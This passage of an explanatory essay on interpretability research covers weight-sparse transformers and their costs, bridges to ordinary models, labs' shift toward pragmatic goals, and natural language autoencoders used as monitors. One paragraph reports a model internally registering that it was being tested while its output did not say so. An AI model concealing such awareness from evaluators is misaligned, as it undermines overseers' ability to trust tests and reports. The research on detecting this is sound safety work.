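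The long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. Those models may therefore use much the same method but spread it over more weights, and if so, better tools could find it. But even in the sparse model, the circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and some of its minor parts add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily trace the circuit without already knowing its task.

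The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. But researchers have struggled to keep the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

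Describing a sparse model takes more bits than its nonzero weights' values alone, because the description also has to give each one's position. When one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, each position takes about 11.4 bits and each value takes 16. Ten million nonzero weights therefore take about 270 million bits, which a person could read in a little over a year and a half at the slowest rate in the earlier table. Doubling the size of the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights adds only about one bit per nonzero weight.

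Later work supports the idea that sparse training produces more readable parts. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger share than in an ordinary model of 70 million weights. But one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, so explaining it for one task may not be enough.

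Gao and colleagues chose tasks with simple, unambiguous answers, and a programmer could write a short rule for most of them. Their results show that training can hide a short rule that people already know, but not whether such rules exist for harder tasks, such as judging whether a reply is tactful or recognising a half-hidden cup.

It is also unclear why sparse models are hard to make larger. The method is part of the reason, since many neurons stop working during training and computer chips handle scattered weights poorly. But Gao and colleagues also accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". To tell these causes apart, researchers would need to see whether the gap between sparse and ordinary models narrows as the method improves.

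Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of ordinary models, so they also tried using sparse models to study ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with *bridges* that translate the activity of each into that of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed the change across a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. They suggest applying the method only to narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, because this would need far less computing power than explaining a whole model.

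### From full explanations to translations

In spring 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that researchers might understand AI systems before the systems became overwhelmingly powerful. He compared the goal to a highly accurate MRI scan of a model and wrote that recent breakthroughs had put the field "on the right track". A month later, Hendrycks and Hiscott called the search for mechanisms misguided.

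Two leading teams have since moved away from full explanations. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that one of them, Google DeepMind's, had switched from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve more directly. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from the sparse-model project, replied that researchers were still finding simpler and more faithful circuits, and that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to tell what is really happening in a model.

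Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team had long aimed to break models into understandable components and describe how they interact. This has proved difficult to do completely, and the team now focuses on work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

Lindsey attributes the change not only to difficulty but also to harmful actions by AI systems that need investigating now, and to newer models that solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. A team might make the same choice even if full explanations were possible but ten years away. So the change is good evidence that current methods are too slow for immediate needs, but weak evidence that networks have no understandable parts.

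Translating a model's internal activity into text has worked better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes two language models trained together. The first turns a set of internal numbers into a written description, and the second tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. The more accurate the recovery, the more information the description must contain. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Anthropic now bases some of its working monitors on tools like this, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

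The descriptions are short and in plain English, but they are not a short program for what the model does. Both translating models start as copies of the model under study, so each has about as many weights as the original, and those weights count towards the length of the explanation. Each description also covers the model's state at a single moment, and a reader could not use it to predict what the model would do with a different input.

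Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reward the translators for recovering the numbers, and the training doesn't directly require the text to be true or easy to understand. They found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their main examples with other methods. To know whether a particular description is right, a reader has to run a similar check, such as changing the internal state it describes and seeing whether the model's output changes to match.
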